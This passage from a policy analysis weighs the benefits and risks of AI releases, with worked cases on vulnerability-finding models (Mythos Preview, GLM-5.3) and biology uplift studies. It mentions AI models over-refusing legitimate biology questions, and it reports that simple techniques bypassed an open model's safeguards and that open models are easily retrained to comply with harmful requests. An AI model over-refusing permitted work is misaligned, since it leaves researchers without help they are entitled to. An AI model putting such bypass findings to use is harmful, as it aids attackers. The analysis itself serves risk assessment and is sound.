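A positive total may hide large losses for some people. Suppose the $20 million benefit of open weights in the first table goes to large hospitals with staff to run the model, and the $12 million of expected harm falls on small clinics with no security staff. The positive total gives the clinics little reason to accept the release unless someone compensates them or helps protect them. An assessor who counted harm to the clinics double would get $24 million of harm, more than the benefit, and the release would fail. The arithmetic can't determine whether double is the right weight, but reporting results for each group at least lets readers see the choice.

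Governments have treated this question differently over time. Older US guidance on regulatory analysis defined the most efficient option as the one with the largest net benefits, "ignoring distributional effects". A draft revision by the Office of Management and Budget (2023) included distributional impacts among the benefits and costs. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that safety has to be balanced against the benefits people would otherwise give up, but adds that society may also want to control risks that offend its sense of fairness. Some limits already reflect this concern, such as the stricter risk limits that US oil and gas facilities must meet for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

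A developer's profit is a poor measure of the marginal benefit to society, and it can distort the release decision in either direction. Commey points out that restricted access protects subscription revenue, so a company may restrict a model even when society would gain from wider release. Another company may publish weights to undercut a competitor, even though misuse would harm other people.

### Weighing against absolute limits

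Under the basic rule, a large enough benefit can justify any risk. Suppose an AI model would add $1 trillion a year to the world economy but create a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. The expected harm is also $1 trillion a year, so the model breaks even. Over 50 years of use, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 40%.

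Many people think no benefit should justify such a risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) compares proposed "red lines" for AI with the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. Numerical ceilings on risk can also rule out activities that would be allowed if their benefits were weighed against their risks. The risky experiment in Evans's vaccine example passed easily when judged by expected lives, although it had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a billion people. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the UK's Health and Safety Commission considers the same annual probability unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances.

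A risk ceiling also protects against wishful thinking. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable once the results are in, and to claim a benefit large enough to outweigh it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives this as a reason to set the ceiling in advance. A company can still underestimate the risk to stay under the ceiling, so somebody else has to check its figures.

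Supporters of weighing reply that every risk ceiling contains a judgement about benefits, even if nobody states it. Society accepts some deaths from aviation because it values flying. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that greater benefits can justify a looser limit. Maritime regulators used the aviation industry's revenues and safety record to calculate how much benefit should outweigh one death. That method would work badly for AI because revenue misses much of the value of scientific advances. Revenue is also closer to a measure of gross benefit than of added benefit, since customers would have spent some of the money on alternatives.

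A more serious objection is that a ceiling on added risk might block a model that prevents more catastrophes than it causes. Suppose a model would add 0.02 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by helping attackers, but subtract 0.05 points by helping defenders. A ceiling that counted only the increase could forbid a release that lowers the overall risk. The ceiling should therefore apply to the net change, here a reduction of 0.03 points, provided the developer's evidence for the protection is as strong as the evidence for the danger. Benefits that don't reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as faster office work or higher profits, would not count.

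A numerical ceiling is hard to use in practice, mainly because it requires estimating a probability that nobody knows. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable. One company framework graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any specific risk. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological risk was too limited to support a numerical threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends that companies use risk limits mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and not as the sole basis for a decision.

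Other industries combine the two approaches. Above an upper limit, they treat a risk as unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below that limit, companies must reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable". Critics call this standard vague and say it can stifle innovation.

For AI, an upper limit on risk is most defensible for catastrophes from which society could not recover, because no later benefit could make up for an error. A public authority can reasonably consider benefits when setting the limit, but a developer shouldn't be allowed to exceed it because of a particular model's benefits, since the developer would then be deciding whether to exempt itself. The limit also has to cover the combined risk from all models, because small increases accumulate. Below the limit, the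 developer can weigh marginal benefit against marginal risk, and should choose the release option with the highest net value.

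## Worked case: AI that finds software vulnerabilities

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and at writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing rather than releasing it to the public. The programme was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had anything comparable, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* later reported that around 200 organisations had access.

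*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's evidence. It reports thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

People who run software want fewer exploitable flaws in it, and finding a flaw is only the first step. Finding, exploiting, reporting and patching flaws each need a separate comparison with existing alternatives, because a model may be much better than those alternatives at one task and no help with another.

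### What defenders already had

Before April, defenders could use fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to find ones that make it crash, and static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. They could also hire human researchers or use earlier AI models, including open ones.

Fuzzing is the easiest alternative to compare against, because people had already fuzzed the most important software. FFmpeg, a library that handles video for much of the internet, is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, yet Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed for 16 years. Whatever the model finds in such software adds to what fuzzing had found so far. In software that nobody has fuzzed, a fuzzer might have found some of the same flaws for much less money.

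Static analysis is still cheaper and more consistent than AI models. Tenable, a security company that took part in Glasswing, based *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* on more than 500 hours of its own testing. Traditional scanners gave identical results every time and were cheap enough to run continuously, while the number of flaws the AI models reported, and how they ranked them, varied by as much as 30% between runs. A hospital that replaced its scanners with Mythos Preview might lose some of the benefit it already had.

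The model's main advantage over human experts was speed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects reports from Glasswing members. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. The work was also cheap compared with expert labour. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost Anthropic less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug.

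Earlier AI models are the hardest alternative to judge, and most of the dispute has been about them.

### Could cheaper models find the same bugs?

Stanislav Fort, writing for AISLE, which sells AI security tools, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this ability was already widely available. AISLE isolated the function containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in another operating system, FreeBSD, and had eight small or inexpensive models assess the code, with some context about where its data came from. All eight detected the flaw. One of them had only 3.6 billion active parameters (those used at any one step) and cost $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). The OpenBSD bug was harder. One model identified the full flaw, while another classified the code as secure.

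A program that called everything vulnerable would also score eight out of eight. After a reader raised this problem, AISLE gave six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. All six flagged the flawed version every time, but they raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only one model cleared the repaired version in all three runs, and the model with 3.6 billion active parameters never did.

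*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, removed most of the help. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each vulnerability and asked them to find it, without saying where to look. It ran each model eight times on each file.

| Whole-file runs, out of 8 | FreeBSD: right function as main finding | FreeBSD: mentioned, but not as main finding | OpenBSD: right function as main finding | OpenBSD: mentioned, but not as main finding |
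|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

In 80 runs, the models never gave a fully correct account of the flaw, and they named the right function as the main finding only three times. They did much better when Semgrep supplied just the relevant function. In all eight runs, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of how the FreeBSD flaw worked, and Qwen did so in six. Gemini still missed the OpenBSD bug every time.

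AISLE's test gives the model the code that contains the bug, so it measures whether the model can recognise a flaw, not whether it can find the right code. Semgrep's test includes part of the search, so it is closer to what Mythos Preview did. But Semgrep gave the older models only eight tries, while Anthropic made about a thousand runs across OpenBSD's files. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of failing all eight. Semgrep also didn't run Mythos Preview on the same files, so nobody knows how it would have done in eight tries.

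Neither company is a neutral judge. AISLE sells a system that directs models to suspicious code, and it concluded that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep found that filtering code with conventional tools first worked better than giving a model the whole file, a result it called "not unwelcome". A third security firm, Vidoc Security, reached a conclusion close to AISLE's in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, but added that making such work reliable was still difficult. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people cited AISLE's result as evidence for far more than it showed. Nothing in AISLE's result suggests that a cheap model given a large body of code would find the same bugs.

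AISLE's own record is better evidence for its argument because it consists of previously unknown flaws in real software. Since mid-2025, its system, using models from several companies, had found more than 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in over 30 projects. These included all 12 fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Organisations that could buy such a system had a strong alternative to Mythos Preview.

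Anthropic itself published the comparison that comes closest to being equal. It ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the crashes they caused. In the two least severe grades, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595. The older model therefore recovered 42% to 46% of the newer one's result under the formula that Ellington and colleagues applied to scientific models. Both models got the same number of runs, but Fort put the price of Mythos Preview at several times that of Opus 4.6, so a defender with a fixed budget could have run the older model more often and closed some of the gap.

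The answer also varies with the type of bug. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested how well models find missing access checks, which let one user open another user's records and would be serious for a hospital. Mythos found 20 of 144 confirmed flaws, or 13.9%, and ranked 15th of 17. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that cost $4.29 a run, found 16%, and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%. But Semgrep could use Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored those results by a different method. One OpenAI model found 6.5 times as many flaws when run in one software setup as in another, so Mythos's low ranking may reflect the product more than the model.

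### Exploiting is a separate comparison

Mythos Preview had a much larger lead in writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported its results on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 repaired vulnerabilities that university researchers assembled with contributions from AI companies. The table shows these results alongside Anthropic's other comparisons with Opus 4.6.

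| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Share recovered by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes found in open-source projects, two lowest grades | 250–275 | 595 | 42–46% |
| Exploits written, ExploitGym | 15 | 157 | 10% |
| Exploits written, Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 | 1% |

The older model supplies nearly half of the finding but a tenth or less of the exploiting, perhaps because finding a flaw can take one good observation, while an attack usually requires many steps in the right order. If finding mostly helps defenders and exploiting mostly helps attackers, a general release in April would have added more to the risk than to the benefit. This is a better argument for Project Glasswing than the number of bugs the model found, and it holds even if AISLE is right that cheaper models were already good at finding them.

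The split is imperfect because defenders use exploits too. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms to its ability to write one. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that the model could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. Also, Anthropic itself ran every trial in the table.

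Mythos Preview also led in outside testing. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

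AISI repeated the test in May with a newer version, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Differences between versions explain some of the early scepticism. Epoch AI found that several comparisons had used an early Mythos Preview that was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to Glasswing members was much stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing, and estimated that the stronger version was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

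### What defenders found when they used it

Mozilla and the curl project had opposite experiences. In a single release, the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an article arguing against a government shutdown of the models. Anthropic had already sent Mozilla reports of 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, all of them real. The Mythos Preview bugs were in addition to those, but a longer search with Opus 4.6 might have found some of the 271.

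The maintainers of curl, a library that many programs use to transfer data, received one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives from Mythos Preview. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had. People had already audited curl unusually heavily, reportedly with several AI scanners, so its result comes close to measuring the model's marginal benefit over the best tools already in use. Firefox is a far bigger program, with many more places for bugs to remain. Most software has had much less scrutiny than curl, so its owners could expect more from the model, but also from the scanners that curl had already used.

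Epoch AI also counted the high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The totals were 142% above the 2025 monthly baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The timing suggests that Mythos Preview contributed to the increase, but spending rose at the same time. Anthropic offered its $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Suppose the same money spent on older models would have raised the May figure from 100 to 250. The new model would then account for 112 of the 262 additional vulnerabilities. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. A randomised comparison with an older model on the same budget could settle the question.

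### Did patching keep pace?

Carlini and colleagues wrote at launch that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found. Part of the delay in patching was deliberate, because Anthropic paid security contractors to check reports so that maintainers would not have to sort through bad ones. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports reviewed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that this figure leaves out the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, which determines how much expert labour each real discovery requires.

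Later counts are much larger, but they cover vulnerabilities found or reported, not those fixed. By September, Anthropic was crediting Glasswing members with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and Transformer gives the company's own tally of disclosures as 1,596.

Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it. Just Security points out that organisations have for years taken weeks to months to apply patches. In open-source software, publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. For six Firefox releases, the model used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users to build working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. A project that repairs hundreds of bugs at once may therefore reveal hundreds of flaws to attackers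 before its users update.

Mozilla had the staff to fix 271 bugs in one release. There is no public evidence that smaller projects kept up with their bug reports. For a volunteer with a backlog of genuine reports, a model that writes and tests good fixes would be more useful than one that finds another flaw.

### A benefit with few alternatives

Similar models have also produced security proofs that defenders could hardly get before. In October 2026, Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). While fuzzing can reveal that a flaw exists, a proof can establish that a certain kind of flaw is absent for every input it covers. A computer checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model's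 judgement.

Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. Nobody was going to verify 123 libraries if each took anything near that much work, so for most of them the realistic alternative was no proof at all. The marginal benefit of the proofs is therefore close to their gross benefit. Attackers have little use for a proof that code is safe, which is a clear reason for benefit and risk to differ.

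It would still be wrong to credit the project with 123 times 20 years of labour. The seL4 proof covers far more than the new proofs, because it shows that the system does what its specification requires. One of the new proofs shows only that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude also patched some bugs before completing the proofs, and a fuzzer might have caught a few of those bugs.

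### Saxe's case for broad access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that restriction makes the public less safe. Saxe says a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, so discovering more unknown flaws adds little to what such attackers can do. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own code before releasing it. Attackers also tend to avoid closed models, where the developer may notice and block them, and can use open models that are only a few months behind. Saxe concludes that developers should make their best closed models widely available, with monitoring.

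He goes further and wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He argues that otherwise much of the democratic world's software may come to depend on Chinese models, and he considers that a far greater danger than the help attackers would get from the American ones.

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe notes that people once feared fuzzing and Metasploit, a toolkit for testing break-ins, would mainly help attackers. He thinks defenders gained more from both. He also argues that if a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back, AI should already have caused a visible surge in breaches.

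Saxe says attackers usually get in through basic problems that defenders have neglected, such as exposed administrator pages, weak login protection and software with known flaws. If so, by the consistency test, finding unknown flaws does less for defenders too. Saxe answers that AI agents could eventually fix the basic problems as well, perhaps with a hundred agents for every human security engineer. That might be the largest benefit of all, but Glasswing's vulnerability counts don't measure it, and it depends on products that companies still have to build.

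Saxe's argument also fits skilled attackers better than unskilled ones. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. A monitored service can catch some people who try this, so the objection only slightly weakens Saxe's case for wider access to closed models, but it weakens his case for open weights more. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe himself lists the ability to find unknown flaws "in the shadows" among the things open models give attackers. He thinks trying to deny attackers access won't work. ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now* notes that he left Meta, where he was AI security tech lead, to co-found a security company, which may give him a commercial interest in wide access.

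### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August 2026, and Anthropic published its case against the release on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They judged that the release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

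The risk added by GLM-5.3 should be measured against GLM-5.2, which attackers could already download, rather than against safeguarded Claude. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which could rarely write a working exploit. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the new model wrote one in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.2 was as weak at exploits as Opus 4.6, GLM-5.3 added a lot of risk even by this stricter comparison.

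Better safeguards might not have reduced the risk much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic's complaint about lax safeguards is therefore hard to separate from an objection to any open model this skilled, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones.

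GLM-5.3's benefit to defenders should be judged against GLM-5.2, which they could already run on their own machines, as Hugging Face's investigators had done when commercial models refused to help. In Semgrep's test for missing access checks, GLM-5.3 found 11.7% of the flaws, down from 16% for GLM-5.2. The test covers only one type of flaw, and a model that writes better exploits should also be better at confirming that suspected flaws are real. Still, there is much less evidence for the defensive gain than for the offensive one. The argument that open models spread control beyond a few companies applies to them as a group, and GLM-5.2 was already serving that purpose.

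According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 as of 6 October. The absence of such reports after more than a month counts against predictions of immediate disaster. The same absence is weaker evidence that the added risk is small, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with its developer, and investigators may never learn which model wrote an exploit.

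### Which benefits survive

| Claimed benefit of Mythos Preview | Best alternative in April 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws in heavily audited software | AI scanners already in use | Small for curl, larger for Firefox |
| Finds flaws in software that few people have checked | Opus 4.6, or a system such as AISLE's | Real, but perhaps half the advertised size or less |
| Confirms and ranks flaws with fewer false alarms | Older models plus human reviewers | Survives, mainly as a saving of expert time |
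| Gives defenders a head start on exploits | General release on the same day | Survives for a few months |

The organisations with early access and enough staff to fix what they found gained the most. Their users, who are far more numerous, also gained once they updated their software. A small project outside Glasswing benefited only if someone sent its maintainers a confirmed report that they had time to act on.

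The head start was short. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models at this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, and GLM-5.3, an open model, arrived in less than three. AISI had measured GLM-5.2 as four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, give Z.ai's own figures comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On the CyberGym benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, but on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. CyberGym gives the model a description of a known flaw and asks it to trigger a crash, so the similar scores there don't show that the two models are equally good at finding flaws.

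Many organisations install patches slowly, so a four-month head start gives defenders little time. Under Commey's formula, it helps only those who finish before an adversary finds a substitute. But a flaw that Mozilla fixed in the spring stays fixed after attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic can still claim credit for the early fixes, except those that older models would have produced with the same money. For each new bug that Mythos finds from August onwards, the comparison has to include GLM-5.3.

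## Worked case: AI for biology

AI's contribution is harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity, whether the user wants to make a vaccine or start an outbreak. An AI model can write an exploit and test it on the same computer, but someone has to carry out a biological plan in a laboratory before it has any effect.

Assessors should treat two capabilities separately, because different people use them and have different alternatives. One is advice on laboratory work and virology, which general-purpose models give in conversation. The other is the design of new proteins or genomes, which scientists have mostly done with specialised software.

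Developers say AI advice speeds up research and helps more people take part in it. A student who might use it usually has a supervisor, colleagues who know the equipment, written protocols and instructional videos. An experienced virologist has the literature and years of practice. Someone in a remote laboratory or a lone attacker may have only the internet.

### Two studies of novices

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a series of techniques used in virology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools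 blocked, including the AI summaries in search results.

| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Only nine people completed the core series, so the 95% confidence interval for the first ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, meaning AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance for trials of dangerous uplift.

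Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

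Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core series. They overestimated both groups' completion rates, and overestimated the difference between the groups even more. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

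AI made a much larger difference to work that people can do at a computer. Scale AI, which tests AI models, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Here too, the comparison was with internet access alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about 3.4 times as high. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a right answer with and without AI.

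The study is less solid than its narrow interval suggests. Ten people without a science background answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without AI. Only the 47 participants who did the programming tasks were randomly assigned.

Still, some of the gaps are too large to dismiss. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Expert virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, scored 22.2%. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, they scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. Novices could therefore gain more from the same models just by learning when to trust them.

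The two studies are compatible. A novice can use AI to work out how to solve a problem on paper, but must still handle the cells, recognise when something looks wrong and get the later steps to work. A developer that cites the test scores as a benefit to laboratory science has not shown that they translate into better performance in the laboratory.

### Benefit for whom?

The internet without AI was once a sensible comparator for a lone attacker, but never for a student with a supervisor, who can learn a technique by watching someone do it. For a virology design task in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, much as a supervisor might. Novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%, a difference the researchers consider too small to matter. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models complicate the result,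 but it suggests that much of AI's advantage on such tasks comes from finding the right source.

The added benefit for supervised students is probably smaller than the uplift for attackers, because students can already ask an experienced colleague for help and attackers can't. In a remote laboratory without such a colleague, the benefit could be as large as the uplift in the trials. Trained researchers might gain more than either group, since they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. Neither study measured how much AI helps them, although they do most of the research that developers promise to speed up.

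The consistency test also applies to the Active Site trial. A company that cites the trial as evidence that AI gives novices little dangerous help should accept it as equally good evidence that AI gives honest novices little benefit. The trial is weak evidence for both claims because it could easily have missed a large effect.

Both studies used models from mid-2025, and models have improved since. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers an OpenAI model that was first released to a limited group of organisations in June 2026. The model scored higher than any SecureBio had previously tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks, and it could run protein-design software. Errors with DNA sequences caused much of the trouble in Hong and colleagues' trial, and they note that newer biology models make fewer of these errors. The shortage of hands-on skill may take longer to change.

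Students and attackers can already use last year's AI models, so a repeat of the Active Site trial should give the control group the best model already on the market.

Safeguards can also reduce the benefit. In a separate evaluation, SecureBio found that two models, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two biology benchmarks. Yet 89.6% of the participants who had AI in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting around safeguards. The findings come from different models and settings, but together they raise the possibility that refusals substantially hinder honest researchers without stopping a determined novice.

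### Designing proteins with general models

Protein designers often want a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target and may, for example, block a signal a tumour needs. They work mainly in universities and drug companies, and they already have good specialised software, much of it free.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design proteins using only reasoning and code. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of binders for five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets.

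GPT-6.2 and the specialised models together produced this hit rate. OpenAI could isolate GPT-6.2's contribution by replacing its shapes with those from a specialised program and keeping everything else the same.

OpenAI compared its models with specialised programs in computational tests. One benchmark tests the design of proteins built around a given structural feature. An internal OpenAI research model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised program. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The public cannot use the internal model, so its advantage is not a reason for a customer to choose GPT-6.2.

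RFdiffusion was also an old tool to compare against. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) had announced RFdiffusion's second successor almost a year earlier. RFdiffusion3 matched or beat earlier tools in computational tests of a wide range of design tasks.

For the laboratory results, 凤凰网 compares OpenAI's 10.9% with the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. That comparison isn't fair either, because some targets are far easier than others. Shanehsazzadeh (2026) reports in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* that when Anthropic had its Claude models run open-source design tools, 354 of 1,320 designs bound (27%), ranging from 0 of 90 for one target to 72 of 90 for another.

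Comparing individual targets is more informative. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's work, lists the number of successful designs for each target. Anthropic tested four of the same five targets. The table includes two of them, VEGF-A and IL-7Rα, where Claude had some of its highest hit rates, so the table may make the specialised tools look better than they are. For PD-L1, the table gives the result from ten designs by the specialised tool described in *SeedProteo* (2025). The percentages for GPT-6.2 below assume that OpenAI divided its 322 designs equally among the five targets, about 64 each.

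| Target | GPT-6.2 with specialised models | Specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| VEGF-A | 8 designs bound (about 12%) | 54 of 90 (60%), run by Claude |
| IL-7Rα | 3 designs bound (about 5%) | 49 of 90 (54%), run by Claude |
| PD-L1 | 5 designs bound (about 8%) | 7 or 8 of 10, *SeedProteo* |

The open models in Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) had hit rates of 36% to 88% for small binders, and PD-L1 was one of their targets too.

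The specialised tools did several times better on all three targets in the table, but this isn't a controlled comparison, because different laboratories made the measurements and each team decided how strictly to filter its designs before testing them. Neither 凤凰网 nor oaoage mentions a laboratory test of a specialised tool alongside GPT-6.2. A fair comparison would give each system the same targets, computing budget and number of designs, and send all the designs to one laboratory without labels showing which system made them.

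Until someone runs that test, the evidence suggests that GPT-6.2's own designs add little for a laboratory that wants binders and can run the specialised software. A laboratory that can't run the software could have an AI agent do it. Anthropic's agents installed the tools, chose where on each target to bind and ranked the designs, with no human help in any design decision. But they relied on about 16,000 words of expert instructions, which Anthropic has published, and used up to $10,000 of computing for a single target.

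The agents' main benefit may be saving expert labour. 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound to one target, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. But Claude's reading list included the competition's results, and the human entrants had different budgets.

GPT-6 may have other benefits. Users can describe the shape they want in ordinary language, and the models attempted 14 kinds of protein task. When GPT-6.2 redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. That rate is much higher than for the new binders, but the task was different because the antibodies already worked. The marginal benefit can't be determined without a specialised tool's results on the same antibodies.

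The same open tools also limit the marginal risk, since an attacker who can run them gains little from a weaker design tool. But an agent that removes the need for expertise could help an unskilled attacker as well as a small laboratory, though both would still have to make and test the protein.

### What Evo 2's users lost

Evo 2 is an open AI model that predicts and generates DNA sequences. To reduce its risk, its developers excluded all viruses that infect humans, animals or plants from its training data, giving up some of the model's benefit. The US government's July 2026 research policy largely exempts purely computational work, so such choices are mostly up to developers.

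The exclusion worked as intended in the released model. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when asked for sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model is also poor at predicting how mutations affect the excluded viruses.

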